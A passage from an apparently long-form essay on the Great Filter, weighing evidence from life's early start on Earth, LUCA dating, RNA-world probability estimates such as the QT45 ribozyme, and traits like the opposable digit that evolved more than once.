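Red dwarf stars offer another test of the model. They can last a trillion years, and the chance of completing n hard steps grows with the nth power of the time available. If their planets were as habitable as Earth, the model would predict 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times as many successes per planet as around a star like the Sun, and it would be surprising that we orbit a yellow star. The authors therefore predict that something makes red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable. Proof that these planets are good homes for complex life would count against the model.

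The result also depends on the rule for learning from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, the same model favours fast rates.

### Are these steps only our own family history?

In "A Lonely Universe" (Inference, 2022), his review of the study, Charles Lineweaver compares its method to timing a crow as it solves a series of puzzles. In this analogy, 40 minutes of a 50-minute session have passed. The crow solved the origin of life near the start and reached human-like intelligence about a second ago. The times give some information about the puzzles, but they apply to other planets only if those planets also have a crow trying to solve them.

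He objects that three of the four steps (eukaryotes, their form of sex, and human-like intelligence) arose only in our own lineage, while hundreds of other major lineages evolved for billions of years without them. All known life shares only the fourth, the origin of life. If our closest relatives in the universe did not take these steps, he sees no reason to expect unrelated life to take them. He likens estimating their rates to using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to predict when it will happen on other planets.

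The comparison with the crow leaves out the selection effect at the centre of the study. Lineweaver infers that life should be common because the crow solves the first puzzle quickly, but this is much weaker evidence if only crows that finish the series can report their times.

The failure of other lineages to become eukaryotes is also weaker evidence than it seems. The model's rates are per planet, not per lineage, so a hard step would produce many failures and a single late success. We would see the same pattern if the first eukaryotes took the available niches and kept others from evolving later.

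In his exchange with Hanson in Inference, Lineweaver adds that life evolved separately on isolated continents for tens of millions of years without producing anything like humans. This is some evidence about the rate, but not much. If four landmasses were each isolated for 50 million years, and intelligence had an expected time of a billion years on each, there would still be an 82% chance that none of them produced it.

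Lineweaver has a stronger argument about routes. Other planets might reach intelligence through steps that have no counterpart here, and the date of the first eukaryote gives us no information about those steps. Carl Sagan similarly argued in the 1990s that many improbable paths can add up to a probable result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if a much easier path existed, we should expect our own ancestors to have taken it. This reply works against a single easy path but less well against a very large number of hard ones, because observers would then each find an improbable history behind them even if intelligence of some kind were common.

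Our late arrival still counts against that possibility. If the many paths together made intelligence likely on a planet like Earth, some species should probably have developed it long before four-fifths of the window had passed, unless the environment prevented it. Brewer and colleagues treat our lateness as weak evidence that intelligence develops slowly, and suggest that this holds whether intelligence is defined narrowly or broadly. So the objection most weakens the rates for eukaryotes and sex as estimates for other worlds. It weakens the two-step model less, because that model relies only on the origin of life and the arrival of observers. The objection also doesn't make intelligent life elsewhere more likely, since Lineweaver expects human-like intelligence to exist only on Earth.

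## What life's early start on Earth says about its origin

Earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest commonly cited fossils are 3.7 billion years old, and a recent genetic study suggests that cells already existed 4.2 billion years ago. Some researchers think this early start is strong evidence that life begins easily wherever conditions suit it. If so, the origin of life would contribute little to the Great Filter. The early start supports this view more than the date of any of the other three transitions does, but all four dates together do little to rule out very long waits.

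### A lottery with an early winner

Lineweaver and Davis, in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth* (2002), compared the origin of life to a daily lottery with unknown odds. In their example, everyone in a group has won at least once within twelve days, and one member, picked at random, won within the first three. His early win suggests that the odds are fairly good, and Lineweaver and Davis calculated with 95% confidence that the daily chance of winning was above 12%. Earth resembles this gambler because we had to find ourselves on a planet where life began, but life did not obviously have to begin so soon.

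They estimated that life took at most 600 million years to appear after giant impacts stopped sterilising the planet. From this they concluded, again with 95% confidence, that life arises on more than 13% of planets that are over a billion years old and have the same chance of producing it as Earth had.

The first two rows of the table give their own examples. The third extends the calculation to a much smaller chance.

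| Chance that life begins within 600 million years | Planets with life after 4.6 billion years | Share of those where it began within the first 600 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 32% |
| 3% | 20% | 14% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 130,000 | 13% |

Among planets with life, an early start is only about two and a half times as common when the chance is 30% as when it is one in a million. This evidence is too weak to rule out small chances by itself.

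### How the prior produced the confidence

Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, attributed Lineweaver and Davis's confident conclusion to their prior. Before considering the evidence, they treated all probabilities of life arising, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, which gave almost no weight to probabilities around one in a million.

Brewer instead used a log-uniform prior for the expected wait. He assumed that life began 250 million years into a habitable period that has lasted 4.3 billion years so far. An expected wait of about 250 million years fits that date best, but only about six times as well as an endlessly long wait does. Brewer wrote that if life is extremely rare, we were "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so".

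Flambaum, in *Comment on "Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth"*, raised a different objection. If about ten crucial steps separate the simplest life from humans, we should expect to see an early start however improbable life is. Lineweaver and Davis, in *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis*, replied that if life had started later, observers would have found themselves on an older planet. This holds only if the planet stays habitable long enough, and Earth has perhaps one or two billion habitable years left. If life had begun three billion years later and evolved at the same pace, Earth would have become uninhabitable before humans evolved. Lineweaver and Davis accepted that their argument would fail if life had to start early or not at all.

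Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, included this selection effect in their calculation. They assumed that evolution needs some minimum time to produce observers, which sets a deadline for the origin of life. If life starts easily, it will almost certainly appear as early as it did on Earth. If life is very unlikely to start but does so before the deadline, it is equally likely to have started at any time before then. The likelihood ratio between the two cases is therefore the time available before the deadline divided by the time life took to appear.

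| Scenario | Life appeared within (Ga) | Deadline (Ga) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 0.01 | 3.0 | 300 |
| Optimistic | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Conservative | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

No direct evidence supports the first row. The last row applies if evolution needs at least 3.1 billion years, or if only a young planet can produce life. Lineweaver and Davis had mentioned a possible reason for the second row, which is that large impacts might have supplied heat and chemical imbalances that life needed to get started. In that case life would begin early or never, so its early date would be almost no evidence of how easily it begins.

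Spiegel and Turner then tried three priors. One was uniform in the rate and another was uniform in the expected wait, and the evidence barely changed the result under either. The third was log-uniform, with expected waits from a million to a trillion years. In the optimistic scenario, the evidence lowered the probability of a wait above a billion years from 50% to about 12% under this prior.

That result depends on the longest wait the prior allows. With a limit of 10²² Ga, long enough that life might arise only once in the observable universe, the prior probability of a wait above 1,000 Ga is 76%. Life's early start reduces this to about 32% under the optimistic dates, so it is evidence against life being very hard to start but doesn't rule that out.

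### Kipping's odds ratio

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping tries to avoid the dispute over priors by comparing two extreme cases instead of estimating the rate at which life begins. In the fast case, life typically begins much sooner than the date of its first known traces, and in the slow case, much later. Kipping also treats the time that life needs to produce observers as unknown, while Spiegel and Turner had set it in advance.

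Let T be the length of the habitable window and t the time from its start to the first evidence of life. Kipping starts the window with the earliest evidence of liquid water, 4.404 billion years ago, and ends it when plants die out 0.9 billion years from now, so T is 5.304 billion years.

Suppose first that life and intelligence are both slow. As in the hard-step model, every pair of waits that fits into the window is then equally likely. On a graph with one wait on each axis, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2. The evidence shows that life took no longer than t. Intelligence took at least as long as the time from that first evidence to now, and at most t longer. These limits mark out a small square of area t², so the chance of landing in it is

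t² ÷ (T²/2) = 2t²/T²

If life is fast and intelligence slow, the first wait is close to zero. Only the second wait matters, and it is equally likely to take any value up to T. Its chance of falling within a range of length t is t/T. Dividing this by the chance in the slow case gives the odds in favour of a fast start:

T / (2t)

The odds would be T/t if life only had to appear before the window closed. They are half that because intelligence must still evolve afterwards, and this requirement favours an early start even when life is slow to begin.

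The simple formula applies as long as the whole square lies inside the triangle. This requires t to be no longer than the habitable time Earth has left, taken here as 0.9 billion years. If the first evidence of life comes later than that, part of the square falls outside the triangle and Kipping uses a longer formula.

| Evidence of life | Age (Ga) | t (Ga) | Odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|---|
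| Microfossils, Western Australia | 3.465 | 0.939 | 2.8 to 1 (longer formula) |
| Stromatolites, Greenland | 3.7 | 0.704 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 to 1 |
| LUCA | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 to 1 |

Stromatolites are layered structures that microbes build. The carbon in the zircons contains unusually little carbon-13, which can be a sign of life, but the carbon's source is disputed. In *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, Westall (2025) warns researchers to consider non-living causes when interpreting such early evidence.

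Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, used the estimated age of the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), the population from which all known life descends, to calculate the odds that life starts quickly on Earth-like planets. The odds passed 10 to 1, a common threshold for "strong evidence", for the first time. They rise to about 15 to 1 if Earth stays habitable for another 1.8 billion years, and stay above 11 to 1 no matter when Earth stops being habitable. They stay above 10 to 1 even if an unknown civilisation existed 350 million years ago.

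Kipping describes these odds as minimums because they assume that intelligence evolves slowly. If it evolves faster, life could have started later and still produced intelligent observers by now, so its early start would be stronger evidence that life begins quickly. When Kipping averaged over the possible rates at which intelligence evolves, the odds from the zircon date rose from 8.7 to about 9.5. The same model gave odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence rarely evolves.

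### What 13 to 1 leaves open

The odds do not limit how slow a slow start could be. Expected waits of 100 Ga and 10²⁰ Ga predict the early date equally well, so a slow step could have a strength of 1 or 19. The conclusion also depends on the prior. Someone who began with even odds should now be 93% confident in a fast start, while someone who began at 100 to 1 against a fast start should still think a slow one about eight times as likely.

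The minimum also depends on treating everything between the first life and humans as one step. If several slow steps follow the origin of life, life has to start earlier, as Flambaum argued. Repeating the calculation with two such steps lowers the odds from 13 to about 9, and with four to about 5.6. Four later steps would make five hard steps in all, which the spacing of events on Earth allows. The evidence still favours a fast start, but the odds no longer pass the threshold of ten.

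Kipping adds that the result doesn't show how common Earth-like conditions are. If only one planet in a trillion has them, life could start quickly on all of those planets and still be extremely rare. The filter would then be the scarcity of suitable planets. He also cautions that the 13 to 1 figure depends on a recent estimate of when LUCA lived, which further study may overturn.

### How old is LUCA?

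No fossil of LUCA exists, so biologists estimate its age with a molecular clock. They count the differences between related genes to work out how long ago the genes separated, using fossils of known age to estimate how fast the differences build up.

The method has particular trouble with LUCA, because errors accumulate towards the root of a tree, and LUCA is the root of an ordinary gene tree. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* by using five pairs of genes, each formed when a single gene duplicated before LUCA lived. LUCA's descendants inherited both copies, so each gene tree contains LUCA twice, once on each side of the duplication. Any later split between species also appears twice and must have the same date on both sides. This technique, called cross-bracing, lets each fossil date constrain two places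 in the tree.

Moody and colleagues used 13 calibrations. LUCA could be no younger than 2.95 billion years, because rocks of that age contain signs of oxygen-producing photosynthesis. It could be no older than the collision that formed the Moon about 4.51 billion years ago, which would have sterilised the planet. The evidence for a burst of impacts 3.7 to 3.9 billion years ago is doubtful, so they rejected the limit used in some earlier studies, which had assumed that no life could survive such a burst.

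One version of the molecular clock dated LUCA, the last universal common ancestor, to between 4.18 and 4.33 billion years ago, and another dated it to between 4.09 and 4.32 billion. LUCA seems to have been about as complex as a modern bacterium, with roughly 2,600 proteins and an early immune system, so life must have begun some time before it.

The odds are sensitive to the date. They fall to 8.4 to 1 if the date is 4.09 billion years ago. Moody and colleagues, who warn that the clock may fail badly over such long periods, also give a broader range of 3.94 to 4.52 billion years ago. At the younger end of that range, the odds fall to 5.7 to 1.

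Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets*, identified one way a standard molecular clock could fail. Life now builds proteins from a standard set of 20 amino acids, but early life probably used fewer. When a new amino acid joined the set, many proteins may have changed quickly, and under a standard clock this burst would look like a long period of gradual change. In simulated data, ignoring one such addition made the whole tree appear 21% too old.

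The effect on real proteins was smaller. Douglas and colleagues studied the enzymes that attach amino acids during protein-making. A standard clock, when allowed to give dates before Earth formed, made this family billions of years older than Earth, which is impossible if life began here. Allowing for one extra amino acid moved the date between 0.3% and 3.7% closer to Earth's age in four tests, but further away in two others. Two of the five gene pairs that Moody and colleagues used belong to this family, although leaving out any one pair gave them similar dates. Douglas and colleagues took the published age of LUCA as an input, so their work shows a weakness in the method but does not provide a new age for LUCA.

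Boden, Ni and colleagues (2026) estimated an even older age for LUCA, 4.38 to 4.39 billion years, in *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*. With this age, Kipping's formula would give odds of more than 100 to 1. However, they had set 4.40 billion years as the oldest age allowed, and an estimate this close to the limit may reflect the limit more than the genetic data. Their range of 4.34 to 4.40 billion years doesn't overlap with either of the main ranges from Moody and colleagues. *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* (2025) also reports that the choice of bacterial fossils and chemical traces considerably affects the estimated dates. An early LUCA looks plausible, but its age is too uncertain to establish that the odds exceed 10 to 1.

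### One formula for the earlier results

In October 2026, Brewer and colleagues showed how the earlier calculations fit together. Let λ be the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet, N the number of such planets, T the length of the habitable window, A the time since the planet became habitable, and t the time life took to begin. The likelihood of what we observe is proportional to three factors multiplied together:

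(1 − e^(−NλT)) × (1 − e^(−λA)) / (1 − e^(−λT)) × λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λA))

The first is the chance that life begins on at least one planet. The second is the chance that life has begun by now on a planet where it begins at some point in the window. The third is the probability density of life beginning at time t, given that it has begun by now.

Brewer's 2008 formula was the third factor alone, while a simplified version of Kipping's contains the second and third. Neither formula is wrong, but they differ in which facts are taken as known in advance and which count as evidence. If life took 0.5 billion years to appear on a planet now 4.5 billion years old, the third factor favours the best-fitting rate over very slow rates by about 3.3 to 1. Adding the second factor, with a window of ten billion years, raises this to about 7.4 to 1.

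With 10²⁰ habitable planets, the first factor stays close to 1 until the expected wait approaches 10²¹ Ga. The full likelihood is nearly flat between about 100 Ga and 10²⁰ Ga, so Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start does not rule out pessimistic rates. The formula treats t as the exact time life began, but fossils give only an upper limit on that time, so the formula penalizes extremely fast rates in a way that Kipping's full calculation does not.

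### What a second origin would prove

A second, independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence than life's early start on Earth, because our existence guarantees that we find life here but not on Mars. Spiegel and Turner considered the case in which life arose on Mars during a period of 0.5 Ga, with the same rate λ as on Earth. The chance of this happening was 1 in 2,000 if the expected wait is 1,000 Ga, and 1 in 2 million if it is a million Ga. Life's early start on Earth doesn't help us choose between these two waits, but life on Mars would favour the shorter by a factor of a thousand.

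Under the log-uniform prior that reaches 10²² Ga, life's early start on Earth leaves a 32% probability that the wait for life exceeds 1,000 Ga. Finding that life began independently on Mars would reduce that probability to less than 1 in 100,000. The origin of life would then almost certainly contribute less than about 2.3 orders of magnitude to the filter on planets like Earth. This assumes that life starts at the same rate on both planets. If something unusual about the Solar System helped life start on both, we could infer less about planets around other stars.

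The evidence for life on Mars has so far been ambiguous. When Spiegel and Turner wrote, one team had reported about 20 parts per billion of methane in the Martian air, which microbes might have produced, but another analysis of the same data put the upper limit at about 3. In September 2025, NASA announced a possible sign of ancient life in a mudstone that its Perseverance rover had drilled in Jezero crater. The rock contains organic carbon and small spots of iron minerals that microbes often produce on Earth, but nonbiological reactions might also explain them.

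Even confirmed life on Mars might not have arisen independently. Impacts have thrown rocks from Mars to Earth, and living cells might have travelled inside them. If life began on one planet and spread to the other, finding it on both would be evidence of only one origin. A Martian origin for life on Earth would also slightly weaken the argument from its early date. Kipping estimates that Mars could have had oceans 4.5 billion years ago. That would give life about 0.3 billion years to arise before LUCA and lower the odds to 9 to 1, or 10.5 to 1 with the longer future for Earth.

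Living Martian cells could probably show whether life on Mars and Earth had a common origin. All known cells share a genetic code, the machinery for making proteins, an almost universal set of amino acids with the same handedness, and the energy-carrying molecule ATP. Martian cells with the same arbitrary details would point to common descent, while a different code and amino acids of the opposite handedness would suggest a separate origin. Ancient minerals and fossil shapes are unlikely to preserve enough of this chemistry to distinguish these possibilities.

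## How improbable the first living chemistry looks in theory and in the laboratory

One way to estimate how hard it is for life to begin uses chemistry instead of dates. Researchers count the possible arrangements of molecules, estimate what fraction of them could start life, and work out how many could form on a young planet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that published models of the chance of life beginning on a planet span about 100 orders of magnitude.

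### Why RNA is the usual target

RNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds: A, C, G and U. Because A pairs with U and C pairs with G, one strand can act as a template for a complementary strand, and copying the complement gives the original sequence again. Some RNA strands, called ribozymes, also fold into shapes that speed up chemical reactions.

In modern cells, DNA stores the instructions for making proteins, and proteins copy the DNA, so neither could easily have come first. RNA can do both jobs. It also forms the active part of the ribosome, the structure that makes proteins in every cell. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, considers it virtually certain that RNA copying came before proteins with genetically encoded sequences. Whether RNA came first is less clear. It may have replaced a simpler chain molecule, or arisen from a network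 of small molecules that helped make one another.

Natural selection requires something that makes copies of itself with occasional errors. Most chemical estimates therefore give the probability that random RNA includes a strand that can copy RNA, including its own sequence.

### One sequence among 10²⁴

An RNA strand of 40 letters has 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible sequences. One copy of each would weigh about 26 kilograms. A strand of 100 letters has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, and one copy of each would weigh about as much as 40 million Suns. Each extra letter multiplies the number of sequences by four, which adds 0.6 orders of magnitude.

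These numbers measure the difficulty only if just one sequence can copy RNA. Totani (2019) suggests in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe* that perhaps 10,000 of the 40-letter sequences could, which would raise the chance that a random strand works from 1 in 10²⁴ to 1 in 10²⁰.

Joining short pieces may produce long strands much faster than adding one letter at a time. But any one strand is no more likely to have the right sequence, because a strand made from two 20-letter pieces still has 10²⁴ possible sequences.

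Early selection could help far more. Suppose a 40-letter molecule consists of four 10-letter blocks, and each correct block survives and multiplies without the others. Finding one block takes about a million tries, so finding all four takes about four million tries instead of 10²⁴. This works only if each block has some advantage of its own.

Higgs thinks selection probably started before the first ribozyme, because RNA can be a template for new strands without a catalyst. Strands that resisted damage or separated easily from their complements would have become more common. He doesn't expect this to have steered RNA towards useful sequences, which still had to arise by chance, but this copying could have supplied copies of them. Those copies would matter because a lone copying ribozyme cannot copy itself; it needs another strand as its template. If chance had to produce two matching strands,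 the required length in Totani's model would effectively double. Nobody has yet demonstrated copying without a catalyst over many generations.

The simple count can also understate the odds against a working strand. Nucleotides come in left-handed and right-handed forms and can link up in more than one way. If chance determined either the handedness or the linkage, with two options at every position, the odds against a 45-letter strand would rise by about 13 orders of magnitude. Higgs assumes that earlier chemistry had already made both uniform.

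### Random assembly on a planet

Totani turns the search into a number of planets. In his model, nucleotides attach to growing strands one at a time on clay, until the supply of reactive nucleotides runs out. The process then starts again the next year. Long strands are very rare because each one needs many additions before the supply runs out. If the required strand has l letters and only one sequence works, the expected number of origins of life is roughly

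stars × habitable planets per star × nucleotides per planet × number of cycles / (l! × 4ˡ)

Totani assumes one habitable planet for every ten stars, 10²⁵ nucleotides in each planet's ponds, 500 million yearly cycles, and that every successful strand goes on to evolve. For a 40-letter strand, the factor l! lowers the odds by 48 orders of magnitude and the choice of sequence lowers them by another 24. The planets, nucleotides and cycles together offset 33 of these, leaving 39. Life would then begin about once for every 10³⁹ stars, and its origin could account for the entire Great Filter.

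| Where one origin is expected | Number of stars | Required length in letters |
|---|---|---|
| Around a single star | 1 | 21 |
| In a galaxy | 10¹¹ | 27 |
| In the observable universe | 10²² | 32 |
| In a much larger universe | 10¹⁰⁰ | 66 |

The last row reflects the theory of inflation, a burst of rapid expansion in the early universe. If inflation lasted twice as long as needed to explain what astronomers see, the universe contains about 10¹⁰⁰ stars. Our existence would then be no surprise even if life were far too rare to appear twice in the part of the universe we can see.

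The RNA length at which life would arise around every star is only 11 nucleotides shorter than the length at which it would arise once in the observable universe. Totani therefore thinks the required length is unlikely to fall in this narrow range, and that life more probably begins many times on a typical habitable planet or almost never.

Koonin (2007), in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*, gets a much more generous result because he ignores the difficulty of making long strands. He assumes that every habitable planet has a huge volume of water, each cubic centimetre of which produces one new strand per second, whatever its length. Over ten billion years, 10²¹ planets would produce about 10⁶¹ strands, enough to include one specific sequence of 102 letters. Koonin calls this rate a gross overestimate and uses it only to set an upper bound.

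He also considers a more demanding starting point, in which life needs both RNA copying and a primitive system for making proteins. Such a system takes at least 1,800 letters, and the chance of it appearing anywhere in the observable universe is below 1 in 10¹⁰¹⁸. Even a generous rate of production changes this probability little, so it depends almost entirely on how complicated the first evolving system had to be.

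### Estimates based on whole cells

Other estimates avoid choosing a particular molecule. Scharf and Cronin (2015), in *Quantifying the Origins of Life on a Planetary Scale*, multiply the number of possible building blocks on a planet by the fraction available and divide by the number each organism needs. They then multiply the result by the number of years and the chance of assembly per year. For Earth, they use 10⁴⁹ atoms, of which 1 in 10¹⁴ is available, and 10¹¹ atoms per organism.

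Scharf and Cronin chose their chance of assembly, about 10⁻³² per year, to give exactly one origin of life in 100 million years, so it is not a prediction. If the true value were 10⁻⁴⁰, only one such planet in 100 million would produce life in that time, and Earth could be one of them. They also show that the value could easily change. If rocks from Mars brought new molecules to Earth 100 times and doubled the chance of assembly each time, it would rise by a factor of 10³⁰.

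Endres (2025), in *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, estimates that a simple cell contains about a billion bits of information, based mainly on the size of a computer program that simulates a small modern bacterium. To accumulate this in 500 million years, chemistry would have to gain only about two bits per year. Endres estimates that about 100 bits' worth of complex molecules pass through a small pool every second, which would be more than enough even if almost all of it were lost.

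The difficulty is keeping the information gained. If progress is a random walk that changes direction about once a year, reaching a billion bits would take about 10¹⁷ years. To finish within 500 million years, the walk would have to hold the same direction for about 250 million years at a time. Endres concludes that something must have protected and reused the useful molecules, though he calls his inputs crude.

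A billion bits is probably far too high a target. The simulated bacterium has about 500 genes and is the product of billions of years of evolution, while a 45-letter RNA strand holds at most 90 bits. In Endres's formula, the same yearly random walk would cover 90 bits in about a thousand years. Much of the apparent difficulty therefore comes from requiring a whole cell to arise by chance. The thousand-year figure isn't a realistic estimate of how long life took to begin, though, because nobody has measured the speed of two bits per year.

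### Why counting combinations can mislead

Protein folding shows how misleading a simple count can be. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually must fold into a particular shape to work. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a chain of 300 amino acids, with two angles at each bond and three likely positions for each angle, which gives more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes. If an ocean full of the protein tried shapes at random, with each molecule testing a trillion per second, finding the right shape would still take far more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe.

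Most proteins fold in seconds because the forces between their parts pull them towards lower-energy shapes, so they don't search through shapes at random. The number of possible shapes is therefore almost useless for estimating how long folding takes. Perhaps unknown chemistry guided the origin of life in a similar way.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that evolution created the funnel by favouring proteins that fold reliably. Before life there was no evolution to do this, so the chemical search may have been random. Their prior therefore allows extremely long waits.

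The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the search was random. Chemistry can favour some outcomes without evolution. For example, uncatalysed copying adds C and G faster than A and U, although Higgs says it is unclear whether such biases make useful sequences more or less common. Folding may not have been a serious obstacle for short RNA. Researchers regularly find strands that fold into working ribozymes in laboratory pools of random RNA, which have no evolutionary history.

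### RNA that copies RNA

Until recently, the ribozymes that could copy RNA were about 150 to 300 letters long, and none could make a full copy of itself or its complement. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, looked for a shorter one. They started with about 10¹³ random sequences and repeatedly selected those that could extend another strand. They found three unrelated families, then mutated and trimmed the best to get QT45, a ribozyme 45 letters long.

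QT45 adds three letters at a time, using short pieces called triplets. In separate experiments, it made its complement and then its own sequence.

| | Complement | Own sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces supplied | All 64 possible triplets | Only the triplets needed, plus one six-letter piece |
| Yield after 72 days | 0.24% | 0.17% |
| Finished strands with no errors | 10.9% | 43.4% |

QT45 got 94.1% of letters right when it made its complement. It made fewer errors when it copied its own sequence, but the researchers had supplied only the pieces it needed. They also had to add the six-letter piece, because QT45 tends to stick to its complement and block copying.

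Gianni and colleagues also had to supply purified ribozymes, templates, a short starting strand, and triplets that already carried the chemical energy for joining. They ran the reactions in slightly alkaline ice at −7°C, because freezing concentrates the RNA in small pockets of liquid.

QT45 copies far too slowly to sustain itself. Its half-life is about 117 days in standard reaction conditions, so about a third of it would break down in the 72 days needed to complete 0.2% of the copies. It also makes too many errors. In the researchers' model, working versions would make up less than 0.5% of the population at its present accuracy, but about 12% if it copied 97.4% of letters correctly, as a larger ribozyme does.

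Another problem is separating the strands after copying. Double-stranded RNA is very stable, and separated strands usually rejoin within minutes, while copying takes hours or days. Attwater, Augustin and colleagues (2025) found in *Trinucleotide substrates under pH–freeze–thaw cycles enable open-ended exponential RNA replication* that triplets can coat the separated strands and keep them apart. The team repeatedly separated the strands with acid and heat at 80°C, then neutralised and froze the mixture so that a much larger ribozyme could copy them.

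Over 21 cycles, one strand of a 30-letter pair multiplied ninefold and the other 31-fold. In a test that began with random sequences, some short strands multiplied up to 60,000-fold. But the experimenters regularly added fresh triplets and ribozymes, and the ribozyme copied only a fragment of itself. To evolve without help, a system would have to copy the whole ribozyme and survive on whatever its surroundings provided.

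Higgs considers the case for ribozymes that copy RNA very strong, because known ones already perform the tasks the theory requires and better ones probably exist. *Brave new RNA world(s)* is more cautious and describes such systems as still far from open-ended evolution. The experiments are compatible with both views, since they show that a short RNA strand can perform the necessary reactions but not that it could sustain a population on the early Earth.

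### Which parts of the estimates change

QT45 is an RNA-copying strand only 45 letters long, whereas those known before it had well over 100. Gianni and colleagues estimate that about 1 in 10¹⁶ random 45-letter strands would fold like QT45 and work in the same way, which amounts to about 10¹¹ of the 10²⁷ possible sequences. A quarter of a milligram of random 45-letter RNA would contain one such strand on average. Because they found three families of RNA-copying strands in such a small sample, RNA-copying strands of all kinds may be much more common than 1 in 10¹⁶.

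But strands that long still have to form, and in Totani's basic model the expected number of 45-letter strands of any sequence on a planet is about 10⁻²² over 500 million years. The table applies his formula to QT45, and its last two rows use his variant of the model in which some strands survive and keep growing in later cycles.

| Assumptions | Stars per origin | Filter strength per habitable planet |
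|---|---|---|
| One exact sequence, made in one cycle | 3 × 10⁵⁰ | 49 |
| Any strand that folds like QT45, made in one cycle | 3 × 10³⁹ | 38 |
| The same, made over 5 cycles with a fifth of strands surviving each | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |
| The same, made over 10 cycles | 3 × 10⁸ | 7.5 |

Counting every strand that folds like QT45 lowers the filter's strength by 11 orders of magnitude, and letting strands grow over ten cycles lowers it by another 31. With Koonin's much faster production of long strands, a planet would make QT45 many times over, and the filter's strength would be close to zero. Estimates based on this one molecule therefore range from no filter to more than the whole Great Filter, and a combined estimate has to allow for that range.

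The most useful new evidence would be measurements of how long strands grow under realistic early-Earth conditions. When Totani reviewed the experiments, researchers had conclusively shown random assembly of strands only about ten letters long, and nobody had reproduced reports of 40-letter strands. Totani's assumption that every successful strand goes on to evolve also looks too generous, since QT45 would probably break down before it could replace itself.

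Even a self-sustaining ribozyme would not explain the genetic code. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that the code was a harder step than the chemistry before it, because cells need complex machinery to read the code, and the code contains the instructions for that machinery. If RNA could already copy itself and evolve, selection might have built the code and its machinery gradually. Koonin accepted that finding a gradual route would rule out his proposal that the whole system arose by chance, but researchers have not yet demonstrated such a route.

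## Traits that evolved many times, with the opposable thumb as the worked case

Neither dates nor chemistry can put a firm upper limit on how hard it was for life to begin. The difficulty of some later steps is easier to estimate because they happened more than once. If a trait evolved independently in several lineages, dividing the number of origins by the time available gives a rate. Birds, bats, insects and the extinct flying reptiles called pterosaurs all evolved powered flight separately, so flight can hardly be astronomically rare on a planet like Earth.

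### Which origins count

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) ask whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that engineers could build something similar. Our own evolution can't show this by itself because of an observation selection effect: any observers will find that they evolved, however unlikely that was. But nothing guarantees that a step observers need also happened in another branch of the tree of life, so only origins outside our own ancestry are evidence that a necessary step was easy.

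They illustrate this with echolocation, the ability of bats and dolphins to find their way by echoes. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets that have observers, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Observers can exist without echolocation, so finding it on Earth makes the 100% hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the 1% hypothesis. The inference would fail if observers needed echolocation to exist.

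Close relatives don't add to the count either. Chimpanzees have grasping hands, but they inherited them from ancestors they share with us.

Like a second origin of life, a single extra origin of a trait would be strong evidence against very long waits, and several are stronger still. If the expected wait β is much longer than the time τ available, the chance of k extra origins is roughly

(τ/β)ᵏ / k!

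Four-limbed animals have lived on land for about 0.35 billion years. If one of their traits were expected to take a million billion years to evolve, the chance of it evolving even one extra time in those 0.35 billion years would be about 1 in 3 million. The chance of it evolving five extra times would be about 1 in 10³⁴.

With a log-uniform prior and exactly one extra origin in 0.35 billion years, the expected wait is below about 7 billion years with 95% probability. Unlike the estimates from dates, this estimate hardly changes when the prior's upper limit is raised.

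### Which animals have an opposable digit

People often list the opposable thumb among the things that made human technology possible. Kümmell and Frey (2014), in *Range of Movement in Ray I of Manus and Pes*, follow the anatomist John Napier in describing opposition as a combined movement in which the thumb swings away from the hand, bends, and rotates. In primates, the rotation turns the thumb's pad to face the pads of the fingers. If the tips of the thumb and fingers can meet without this rotation, the movement is called pseudo-opposition. A big toe can be opposable in the same way.

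| Animal | Where | What closes against what |
|---|---|---|
| Most primates | Hand, foot or both | Thumb or big toe against the other digits |
| Opossums | Foot | A clawless big toe against the other toes |
| Koalas | Hand and foot | Two fingers against three; big toe against the other toes |
| Chameleons | Hand and foot | One bundle of digits against another |
| Some tree frogs | Hand and foot | First digit against the others |
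| The pterosaur *Kunpengopterus antipollicatus* | Hand | Thumb against the other fingers |
| Giant panda | Hand | An enlarged wrist bone against the fingers |

The panda should not be counted among the animals that evolved an opposable thumb, because its "false thumb" is a wrist bone and its real thumb lies alongside the other four fingers. The panda still shows that evolution can produce a grip without an opposable digit.

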